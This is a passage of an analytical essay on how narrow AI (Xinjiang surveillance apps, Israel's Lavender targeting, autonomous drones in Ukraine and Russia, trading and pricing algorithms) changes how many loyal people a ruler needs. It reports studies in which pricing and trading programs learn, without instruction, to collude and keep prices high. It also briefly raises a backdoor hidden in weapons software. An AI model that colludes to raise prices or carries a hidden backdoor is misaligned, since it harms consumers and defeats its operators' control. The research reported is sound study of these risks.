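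Pei has stronger evidence about the people who carry out surveillance than about the technology they use. Local yearbooks mention meetings, informants and blacklists, but the technical details of police software are secret, and Pei acknowledged that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works. His headcounts are therefore more reliable than his ranking of labour above technology. His own comparison with the Stasi also shows how much the technology adds. When somebody travels from Beijing to Shanghai and turns on a phone, the Shanghai police can locate it immediately, which was impossible in East Germany.

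The findings of Beraja and colleagues are compatible with Pei's. Beraja and colleagues measured what extra face recognition did in places that already had police, party cells and informants, so their results don't show what face recognition would do without that organisation. Pei expects foreign governments that buy Chinese equipment to watch people better than before, but not as well as China does, because they can't import the Communist Party's organisation.

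The evidence so far indicates that narrow AI lets each officer keep track of more people and can reduce the number of patrols and clerks a government needs. Governments still need people to decide whom to fear, visit homes and make arrests. No one has shown that a government could keep control with cameras and software if those people stopped work.

But software can make it more dangerous for officers to stop working. The Xinjiang app recorded officers' locations when they submitted information, scored them on their tasks and let supervisors track their performance. One official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. Those who fell short, especially officials from ethnic minorities, risked detention themselves, because the campaign also targeted officials deemed disloyal. An officer who might once have skipped a visit and invented a report now had to explain why the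 app had recorded him somewhere else. He could still refuse openly, and if enough of his colleagues did the same, the government would need other officers to arrest them.

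## Targeting systems and autonomous weapons: needing fewer soldiers

If enough police refuse to work, a ruler can send in the army, as long as the army obeys. Narrow AI can reduce the number of people an army needs in two ways. Targeting systems help choose whom to strike, which used to take large teams of intelligence officers, and autonomous weapons carry out strikes that used to need soldiers. An army can have either without the other. For example, Israel's Lavender software proposed names but human pilots did the bombing, while a drone that attacks any armoured vehicle it finds in a certain area needs no list of names.

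### From a score to a strike list

In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Abraham (2024) identified him as the author in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972, and described software that had since removed much of the bottleneck in Gaza. His account relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) couldn't verify their claims.

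According to these officers, the military gave Lavender data on known militants. The software looked for characteristics the militants had in common, such as frequent changes of phone, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of those characteristics they had. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off score, and a lower one produces more targets but a larger share of people who have these characteristics without being militants. The training data also included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat ordinary emergency work as suspicious.

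Another system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), picks out buildings to bomb, "almost automatically" according to +972 reporting summarised by The Conversation. Where's Daddy? tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day.

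Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender flagged, mostly to check that it belonged to a man. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending an hour on each name would take roughly 250 officers working for a month. A large army could probably manage that, so the hurried checks look more like a choice than the result of a staff shortage.

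The officers also said the military knew Lavender was right only about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it weren't militants, though the number depends on whom the military counts as a militant. Gaza has roughly 2.2 million people, so the software would have wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of those who weren't militants. With that false-alarm rate, the list would be mostly correct only because militants were fairly common. In the earlier surveillance example, where only one adult in 10,000 was an organiser, the same rate would mean that about 19 in 20 alerts were wrong.

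The Israeli military replied that the software only advised and that people made the key decisions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. Both accounts can be true, since an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has formally made the decision and could have refused. But the software replaced much of the work of assembling each case, and the people who used to do that work would have known enough to object.

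Suppliers can also refuse to cooperate. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, and that officers had used them to help choose targets. Microsoft cut the unit off from some services the following month. AI companies have similar leverage, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows, but a customer can often move its data to another supplier.

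Striking difficult targets still takes a lot of human work. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in early 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. It found that AI had replaced 99% of the human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text, but that a strike on a Russian refinery still needed analysts, intelligence officers and special services to prepare it. The flight path usually had more than 1,000 waypoints, to avoid air defences. One drone operator said he received a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages from people he didn't know. Splitting the work like this makes it harder for those involved to refuse together, even when there are many of them.

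### Hitting a target without a radio link

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. In the last few hundred metres, hills can block the signal, the video may arrive two or three seconds late, and jammers around valuable equipment drown out signals within 200 to 300 metres. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones had a success rate of only 10% to 15%.

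A drone that loses its link needs software for up to three jobs:

- **Navigation.** The drone estimates how far it has flown from the way the ground moves across its camera image. Long-range drones also compare the view below with stored satellite pictures and terrain data, so they don't need GPS.
- **Target recognition.** A neural network searches the image for anything that might be a target, then labels it as a tank, a lorry or a person, and keeps track of its position.
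- **Final guidance.** Once the drone has a target, one algorithm follows it from frame to frame while another adjusts the motors to keep the drone flying towards it.

In the most common arrangement, a pilot still picks the target. With a $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot spots a truck on the screen and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. Software like this can follow a target without identifying what it is. The homing system on Russia's Molniya drone follows a moving object that stands out from the background, according to another CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026).

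A drone that only steers itself on the final approach isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. It becomes one if recognition software chooses the target instead. The two drones may look identical and carry the same camera and computer, which would make a ban harder to enforce.

CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews who had needed eight or nine drones for each target often needed only one or two. These figures are estimates from interviews, some with companies that sell the navigation modules, and a hit within what operators call a "reasonable radius" may only disable a tank. But people in several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures.

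Training also became much shorter. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes a lot of practice, but soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. For a ruler worried about disobedience, this may matter as much as the hit rate, because if a pilot refuses orders, the army can train a replacement within a day.

### Drone autonomy in late 2026

In early 2025 CSIS concluded that full autonomy wasn't yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year.

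AI guidance then spread quickly. Short-range FPV drones began to get it on a large scale in 2025, and fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes followed in 2026 (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95% in September 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, including those that people fly entirely by hand.

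Russia has probably gone further with a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us recovered in June and July 2025, but no modem or other radio link in those recovered in October and November. A drone without a radio link can't receive instructions in flight, so either someone sets its target before launch or it picks one itself. Bondar thought it more likely that the drone picks its own target, because it carries an Nvidia computer that can run recognition software and because of how it behaved in combat. She wrote that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that it kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties.

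Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that by December 2026 Russia had drones and cruise missiles that could navigate without satellites, and that some designs could find, select and strike a target without an operator. Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December. The systems can run on a small general-purpose computer that costs about $100.

Swarms are less advanced. V2U drones fly in groups of six or seven with distinctive markings on their wings, and Bondar inferred that they may recognise one another by sight. If air defences destroy one, the others take evasive action and then regroup. The Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised a much more ambitious swarm since 2021, in which one large drone directs up to ten small ones, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used it in combat.

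Autonomous weapons have also been used outside this war. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel didn't establish whether the drones had killed anyone while operating autonomously.

Ground robots are well behind. In August 2026 a Ukrainian brigade sent tracked supply robots with an AI navigation kit on a 17-hour combat mission. The manufacturer, Tencore, called it the first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. But the company was still working on letting the robots keep moving without an operator, communications or GPS, and said most of the missions customers had asked for required this, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).

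Autonomous weapons exist, and they require only narrow AI. A person still chooses the target for most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, but software that can choose targets without a person is cheap and already in use.

### Why soldiers' consent matters

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Rulers have tried to reduce this risk by keeping the army weak, by setting up a second force to watch the first, or by recruiting officers from their own family, region or sect. These methods tend to make the army worse at fighting. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a more serious outside threat needn't make a coup more likely, because a general who seized power would have to face that threat himself.

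Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by refusing to act. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time, twice as often as the violent ones. They were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police defected, though this is partly because soldiers are more likely to desert a ruler who already seems to be losing.

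Two events in 1989 show that the effect of a refusal to use force depends on whether it spreads. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The authorities had assembled armed police and troops, but local leaders held them back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. In Beijing that spring, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army attacked without him.

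Xu's refusal failed because other officers were willing to do what he wouldn't. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer watches what the others are likely to do. Nobody wants to be on the losing side, so an officer who expects the coup to succeed will tend to go along with it, even if he dislikes the plotters. This is why plotters rush to seize a broadcasting station. If they announce that they are already in control and nobody contradicts them, other officers may fall in line and make it true.

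In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had the defence minister and the head of the KGB on their side but failed to create that impression. Boris Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament to denounce them, and pictures of him reached the rest of the country. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

An autonomous weapon wouldn't have held back in Leipzig or responded to Yeltsin on his tank, because it doesn't form expectations about who will win or have relatives in the crowd. Singh's contest would then take place among the people who control the weapons, and controlling passwords might matter more than controlling broadcasting stations. One Ukrainian targeting system already requires a PIN before each mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use it to aim. A ruler could use codes in the same way to stop his own generals from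 using weapons without his permission, unless whoever wrote the software had hidden a backdoor in it.

### From 105,000 people to 6,000

Better software can reduce the number of people a ruler must keep loyal. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army has 100,000 drones and one maintainer for every twenty. If each drone needs its own operator, the ruler depends on 105,000 operators and maintainers. If software lets one operator supervise a hundred drones, that number falls to 6,000. A bonus budget of $1.05 billion a year would then provide an average of $175,000 per person instead of $10,000.

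| | One operator per drone | One operator per 100 drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Maintainers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total staff | 105,000 | 6,000 |
| Yearly bonus each | $10,000 | $175,000 |
| Drones an operator takes along by defecting | 1 | 100 |

With 94% fewer staff, the same money pays each remaining person a bonus more than seventeen times as large. Choosing people also gets easier. A ruler might struggle to find 105,000 trustworthy people, but could perhaps find 6,000 in his home region or among families who have prospered under him. These people would have a lot to lose if he fell.

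But each operator now matters much more. A hundred operators who changed sides used to take 100 drones with them, and now they would take 10,000. Plotters also need to persuade fewer people, so they are less likely to approach someone who reports them. The ruler could require two people to approve each launch, which would add staff, or keep the codes himself, which would make his own office the obvious place to attack.

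Most of the remaining staff are maintainers. Removing every operator would cut the total only from 6,000 to 5,000, so better piloting software soon stops reducing the number of people the ruler needs. Cutting much further would require machines that can diagnose and repair other machines in the field, which is closer to general AI. Maintainers may also be easier to keep than soldiers, for the reason Berkowitz gave about programmers and electricians, since someone who replaces motors in a workshop doesn't have to watch what the drone does.

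### Factories, puddles and occupied buildings

The example leaves out the people who build the drones. Most attack drones destroy themselves on impact, so an army at war needs a constant supply. If it used them as fast as Ukraine built them in 2024, a stock of 100,000 would last about 18 days. Ukraine was making an average of 300 long-range drones a day by August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Factory workers could therefore stop a long war fairly quickly by going on strike. A strike would do much less to stop a ruler from using drones against unarmed crowds, because the ruler might need only a few hundred and could stockpile them in advance.

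Foreign suppliers seem to be a weak check too. Bondar found that American companies had supplied more than half of the 705 AI-related components identified in Russian drones, despite sanctions. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to keep from any buyer. A shortage of people may constrain Russia more. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists for military and civilian work by 2030, and is adding drone courses in schools and universities. Drones have moved many people out of the trenches, but many of them now work as pilots, technicians and instructors.

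Jamming used to be the best defence against drones, but AI guidance has made it much less effective. Defenders can still fool the camera. CEPA, a think tank that covers European security, quoted a Ukrainian developer who warned that trees can confuse targeting software and that it sometimes mistakes glints in puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check what a drone has locked on to. Nobody can call back a drone that has no radio, either. That may be acceptable over enemy trenches, but a ruler wouldn't want it over a capital where his own officials live.

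Robots can sometimes take ground without infantry. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones with no soldiers present. People steered all the machines remotely, and the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines. The Decoder has since reported that drones and ground robots alone captured a Russian position. But holding a position takes people to search rooms, guard doors, deal with prisoners and fix whatever breaks, day after day. A coup leader with many drones would still need people inside the central bank to run it.

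Police work would be harder still. Soldiers at the front usually know that anyone beyond a certain line is an enemy, but opponents in a city look like everyone else and live among the ruler's supporters. An attack drone can kill someone, but it can't question them, search their flat or persuade a neighbour to inform on them. If it kills a suspect, the police also lose the chance to get other names from them. Drones can do some nonlethal police work, though. Israeli forces used them to drop tear gas on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, and a ruler could break up a march the same way without having to trust riot police.

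The most worrying case is a ruler who doesn't care about governing well and only wants to prevent revolt. A few thousand loyal staff might be able to do that by flying armed drones over every large gathering, especially if they also used the cameras and phone tracking described earlier. Nobody has tried this on a whole population, so we can only guess how long it could last. The drones wouldn't help against a strike, because strikers can stay at home, and killing power-station workers wouldn't restore the electricity.

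### Could narrow AI let one state dominate the rest?

A state with far better drones might defeat a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons, though it would then face the problems of occupying the country. If it attacked a nuclear power, it would risk its own cities. To avoid retaliation, it would have to destroy nearly all the other side's warheads first, or shoot down those that survived.

Drones can already damage part of a nuclear force. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones, smuggled into Russia in lorries, to attack bomber bases as far away as Siberia. But bombers parked in the open are the easiest part to find. Suppose a country keeps five missile submarines at sea, and its enemy has software with a 90% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 59% chance of finding all five. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.8% chance of finding each one,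 and it would still have to sink them all at almost the same moment.

These figures are also invented, and the chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, since a new kind of sensor that could find one might well find all of them. But the attacker could never fully test its system beforehand, and even a small chance of losing several cities is a strong reason not to attack. Nuclear deterrence therefore makes world domination through narrow military AI unlikely, at least while submarines can hide, but it doesn't protect people from their own government.

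### Talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement for restricting weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule.

A treaty on autonomous weapons has wide support. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The proposal in the article's title, from Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, would have had members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiate a draft protocol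 by 2028.

In Geneva on 21 November, states promised further discussions to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

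Some observers now want talks outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

Even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons might do little to protect people from their own government. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons extended it to civil wars in 2001, they excluded riots and other internal disturbances. Unless negotiators gave the new protocol a wider scope, a government could join it and still use autonomous weapons against protesters without violating it.

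## Trading and pricing systems: how much wealth and control they can yield

The 6,000 people who ran the drones in the earlier example shared $1.05 billion a year in bonuses. A ruler could pay that out of taxes, but someone not yet in power would need another source of money. Financial markets are an obvious one, because a trading program needs very few staff and its owner can reinvest the profits. If the program were far better than any human trader, its owner might become rich enough to buy other people's cooperation.

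### Why a trader can't just bet more

The main obstacle is price impact, which is how much a trader's own buying or selling moves the price against them. Only a few shares are on sale at the current price at any moment, so large traders split an order into many small ones. Each small order uses up the cheapest shares on offer, so the next one costs a little more.

*Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) traced the size of price impact to how few shares are on offer near the current price. If the number on offer grows in proportion to the distance from that price, a trader has to buy four times as many shares to push the price twice as far, so price impact grows with the square root of the amount traded.

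*The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls this rule one of the most robust regularities found in markets in 30 years. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested it on eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A square root is a power of 0.5, and they measured an average power of 0.489 across 2,299 sets of stock data. They also got about 0.5 for the 1,293 most active traders, so skill doesn't seem to exempt traders from the rule, although a skilled trader may pay less for a trade of the same size.

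As a fraction of the share price, the cost per share is about

Y × σ × √(Q/V)

where σ is the stock's daily volatility (how far its price typically moves in a day), Q is the amount traded, V is the total amount that everyone trades in a day, and Y is a constant near one. The Tokyo data fit that value of Y. By the end of an order, the price had moved by 0.84 × σ × √(Q/V) on average. A trader who buys gradually pays about two-thirds of that, because the early shares are cheaper, and pays a similar cost again when selling. Together that makes Y about 1.1.

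Now suppose a program predicts that a price will rise by a fraction α. Its profit is

Q × (α − Yσ√(Q/V))

The gain grows in proportion to Q, but the total cost grows as Q to the power 3/2, so the cost eventually catches up. Profit peaks when buying one more share would add as much cost as gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives α = (3/2)Yσ√(Q/V), or

√(Q/V) = 2α/(3Yσ)

At this size, price impact uses up two-thirds of the predicted gain and the trader keeps one-third.

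If $1 billion of a company's shares trade each day, with Y = 1 and σ = 2%, and the program predicts a rise of 0.3%, the most profitable purchase is $10 million, or 1% of the day's volume. The predicted gain is $30,000 and price impact costs $20,000, so the trader keeps $10,000, or 0.1% of the sum traded. Buying $20 million would cut the profit to about $3,400, and buying $22.5 million would eliminate it.

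Profit grows steeply as predictions improve. If the program could predict a 0.6% rise, the best trade would be four times as large and would gain twice as much per dollar, so profit would rise eightfold. Halving Y would quadruple profit.

Other studies of trading strategies also find a size limit. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) shows that a strategy could grow without limit if its costs rose only in proportion to the amount traded, but that price impact caps its size. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) applied the same 3/2 power to a strategy for trading gold futures and found in stress tests that the strategy could grow to somewhat under a billion dollars.

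### Scaling up to the world's stock markets

World share trading totaled roughly $114 trillion in 2018 and $155 trillion in 2020, an exceptionally busy year. These totals follow from estimates in Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Suppose one program could predict every stock equally well on every trading day, and every stock had a volatility of 2%.

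| Predicted move | Best trade, as a share of volume | Net gain on the sum traded | Yearly profit, 2018 volume | Yearly profit, 2020 volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 0.6% | 4% | 0.2% | $9 billion | $12 billion |
| 0.95% | 10% | 0.32% | $36 billion | $49 billion |

Even the weakest of these programs would earn enough to pay the drone crews' bonuses. But the US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so $1.1 billion would cover less than an hour and a half of its spending, and $36 billion about two days. The profits are much larger relative to a poor country's budget. Benin's government budget is around $6 billion a year, less than the program would earn by predicting moves of 0.6%.

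The table stops at 10% because *Co-impact* (2018) found that the square-root rule works well only for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. If the rule also held for much larger orders, and daily price changes followed a bell curve, a program that perfectly predicted each day's change would earn about $540 billion a year at 2018 volumes, or about four weeks of US federal spending. Perfect predictions a month ahead would earn four or five times as much, because prices have more time to move and the trader has more time to buy.

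So the formula allows a fortune as large as a state's budget, but other investors rule it out, because they would have to lose that money year after year without changing what they did. Some would stop trading and others would copy the winner's trades, which would move prices sooner and leave less to predict. A program could also trade bonds, currencies and commodities, but it would face price impact and suspicious counterparties in those markets too.

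### Medallion and the speed races

Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has come closest to superhuman trading. Its Medallion fund made about $55 billion in 28 years, or roughly $2 billion a year, according to BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*. The firm had only about 300 employees. Robert Mercer, its former co-chief executive, said its trades were right 50.75% of the time and that "you can make billions that way".

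Simons believed that the fund's algorithms would stop working if it got too large. According to Fortune (2024), he stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, excluded outside investors in 2005, and held the fund to around $10 billion by paying out the profits every year. In 2020 it gained 76%, or about $7.6 billion on a fund of that size. If $10 billion could keep growing at even 40% a year, it would become $8.4 trillion in 20 years. The cap was Simons's own judgement, and a better program might work with a larger fund. But he charged clients up to 44% of profits, so he had a good reason not to set the cap too low.

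High-speed traders make money by reacting first. When a share index jumps in Chicago, some traders in London briefly keep offering shares at the old price, and whoever reaches them first buys cheaply. Ordinary market records show only the winners of these races. Aquilina and colleagues also obtained the failed messages from the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in 2015, so they could see who lost. A typical large British stock had 537 races a day, and the winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The winner gained about £2 on average, and six firms won 82% of the races.

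From this, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in the world's stock markets were worth $4.8 billion in 2018, plausibly between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion, and $6.5 billion to $7 billion in 2020. If the three firms that together won 55% of London's races had won the same share worldwide, they would have made an average of about $0.9 billion each in 2018, before paying for computers and cables. A program that won every race could have made the whole $4.8 billion, but becoming even faster would not have earned it more. Exchanges could also end the races by processing orders in frequent batches instead of one at a time. The researchers calculated that this would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

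### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Companies can also get rich by charging more. Competition normally prevents this, because a rival can undercut a high price. Agreeing with rivals to keep prices up is illegal in most countries, but pricing programs might learn to keep them up without any agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in simulated markets where two programs sold competing products, each choosing from 15 prices. Each program kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for the long-term profit from each price given each possible pair of prices in the previous round. After each round, the program moved one estimate a small step towards the profit it had just made plus 95% of its highest estimate of the profit from then on. It often picked prices at random at first, and less often as it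 learned.

Nobody instructed the two pricing programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. On a scale where 0 is the profit from normal competition and 1 is the profit the two would make as a monopoly, their profits ended up between 0.7 and 0.9.

To see why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to lower its price for a single round. The other lowered its price too, then both gradually returned to the old level. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price lost money overall. When the programs kept no record of past prices, or gave no weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared. So the high prices seem to have depended on the threat of a price war.

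Learning took about 850,000 rounds in a typical set of runs. A shop that changed its prices once a minute would need more than a year and a half to complete that many. But prices started to rise well before the end, and a company could do the training in a simulation. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose but was still substantial with three or four.

Traders have a similar reason to hold back, because each one's buying raises the price for the others. Suppose ten programs predict the same 0.3% rise, and each trades the amount that earns it the most, given what the others trade. Together they would buy about 2% of the day's volume, compared with 1% for a single program trading alone. Their combined profit would be about 70% lower than that single program's, and each would earn more if they all traded less.

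Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading programs that were given an asset's true value and learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. In markets with little random trading and prices that were slow to correct, the programs learned to trade cautiously because a large price move triggered aggressive trading by all of them. In noisier markets, one unlucky loss could lead a program to drop an aggressive strategy that was profitable on average. All the programs then traded cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing, which the paper calls collusion through "artificial stupidity".

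Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that there is no collusion without an agreement or intent. This point matters to a court but makes no difference to the investors on the other side of the trade. A bigger reason for doubt is that Dou and colleagues gave all their programs the same algorithm and settings, and presented the results as a proof of concept.

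Real companies differ from one another, which may make it harder for their pricing programs to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that high prices are harder to sustain when some pricing agents are more patient than others, because an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that nearly all the research deals with markets with only two firms. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people could choose whether to hand their pricing to a program that could collude. Between 45% and 86% did so, but the study found only limited evidence that this increased collusion.

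### Petrol stations and rents

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which got access to AI pricing software in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this criterion, most of them from the summer of 2017.

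Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, reported in a summary with the same title that the software raised profit margins by about 15%. Only stations with local competitors gained. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station used the software, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none did. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, drivers would pay about 4 cents more per litre. Better forecasts of costs and demand should have helped isolated stations too, so weaker competition is the likelier explanation. Stations in these markets also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, much like the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. It isn't clear whether competing stations were using the same software.

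Many competing landlords in the United States used the same software from RealPage, a Texas company, which gave them daily recommendations on what rent to charge. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on private data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. It also accused RealPage of hosting meetings where property managers shared sensitive information. The software's defenders have a reasonable case too. Fisher (2025) described evidence that pricing algorithms make rents respond faster to the market, so rents can fall sooner in a downturn. Landlords were also free to ignore the recommendations.

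RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it can no longer use real-time private data to recommend rents, and any private data it uses to train the software must be at least a year old. A court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The law firm Taft's commentary, *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, concluded that landlords could carry on mostly as before.

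Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The claims cover October 2018 to November 2025, so the settlements average about $1 million per company per year, which may not deter a large landlord. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court hasn't decided who is right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

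The RealPage cases were about competitors sharing data, which competition law already covers. Programs that learn to keep prices high without any contact between competitors are harder to deal with. Clark and Ershov pointed out that in most countries, a company breaks no competition law by adopting such a program on its own. They suggested that regulators could test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it, and flag any program that punishes price cuts. Electricity markets, where a few firms supply the bidding software, are another case for regulators to watch. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) found that owners of large batteries who used the same supplier tended to make similar bids when power was scarce.

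### What money can't buy from a state

Higher rents give a landlord more of the tenants' money, but not control of the police. To turn wealth into power, an owner has to spend it on people or on things that other people depend on.

Lobbying is usually the cheapest way for a company to gain influence over government. A company captures a regulator when it gets the officials who are meant to supervise it to act in its interest, for instance by approving a merger or dropping a case about rents. Capture can be very profitable and do a lot of harm, but the government can still replace the officials. A company rules only if it makes the decisions itself and nobody else can overturn them.

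Companies have ruled territory before. The East India Company won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765 and built an army of about 200,000 men. Its wealth helped, but it governed through soldiers and tax collectors, as other rulers did. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the British Parliament took away its territories.

Someone with a modern trading fortune would probably buy influence over a government before raising an army. In the 2016 US election, James Simons gave millions of dollars to support Hillary Clinton, and Robert Mercer gave millions to support Donald Trump. Both men had made their money at the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and because they backed opposing sides, neither could decide the result through wealth alone. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's main private television channels, gained more political power. He became prime minister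 in 1994 and won two more elections, but he also lost two and had to leave office.

Infrastructure can give an owner more direct power. By his own account, Elon Musk refused in 2022 to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Musk, a private citizen, could limit Ukraine's military operations because its forces had no good substitute for Starlink. That power came from satellites and customers, though. Even a superhuman trading program would help someone buy such a network only if the owner agreed to sell and regulators allowed it.

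Governments can also tax, freeze or seize private wealth. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when police arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and a state company ended up with most of his oil business. In 2020, days after Jack Ma criticised Chinese regulators, they halted his Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. A trading fortune is even easier to take than an oil company because it consists mostly of records at banks and exchanges, which a government can order to block the account. Moving the money abroad puts it under another government with the same powers.

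Wealth is more dangerous when its owner is allied with a ruler. The ruler can protect the fortune from courts and competitors, and the owner can pay for campaigns, buy television stations and reward loyal officials. Together they might dismantle a democracy's checks on power, though the owner would still depend on the ruler's goodwill. A company might not depend on it if its AI workforce produced more than the rest of the world economy, but such a workforce would require general AI.

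### Cutting people off from their money

A state can tax, so it needs trading profits less and gains more from software that monitors payments. Banks already use programs to look for suspicious patterns, such as many small deposits followed by a transfer abroad, and to compare customers' names with sanctions lists. A government could use the same programs to find people who donate to an opposition group, then add them to a list of blocked customers.

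False alarms would be as common as in the surveillance example, but acting on them would take much less work. A bank can freeze an account from an office, and the employee who enters the order may know nothing about the person except a name and number. Every shop's card reader then declines the person's card automatically. The ruler would still need bank staff and engineers, but the police could no longer protect the target by refusing to act.

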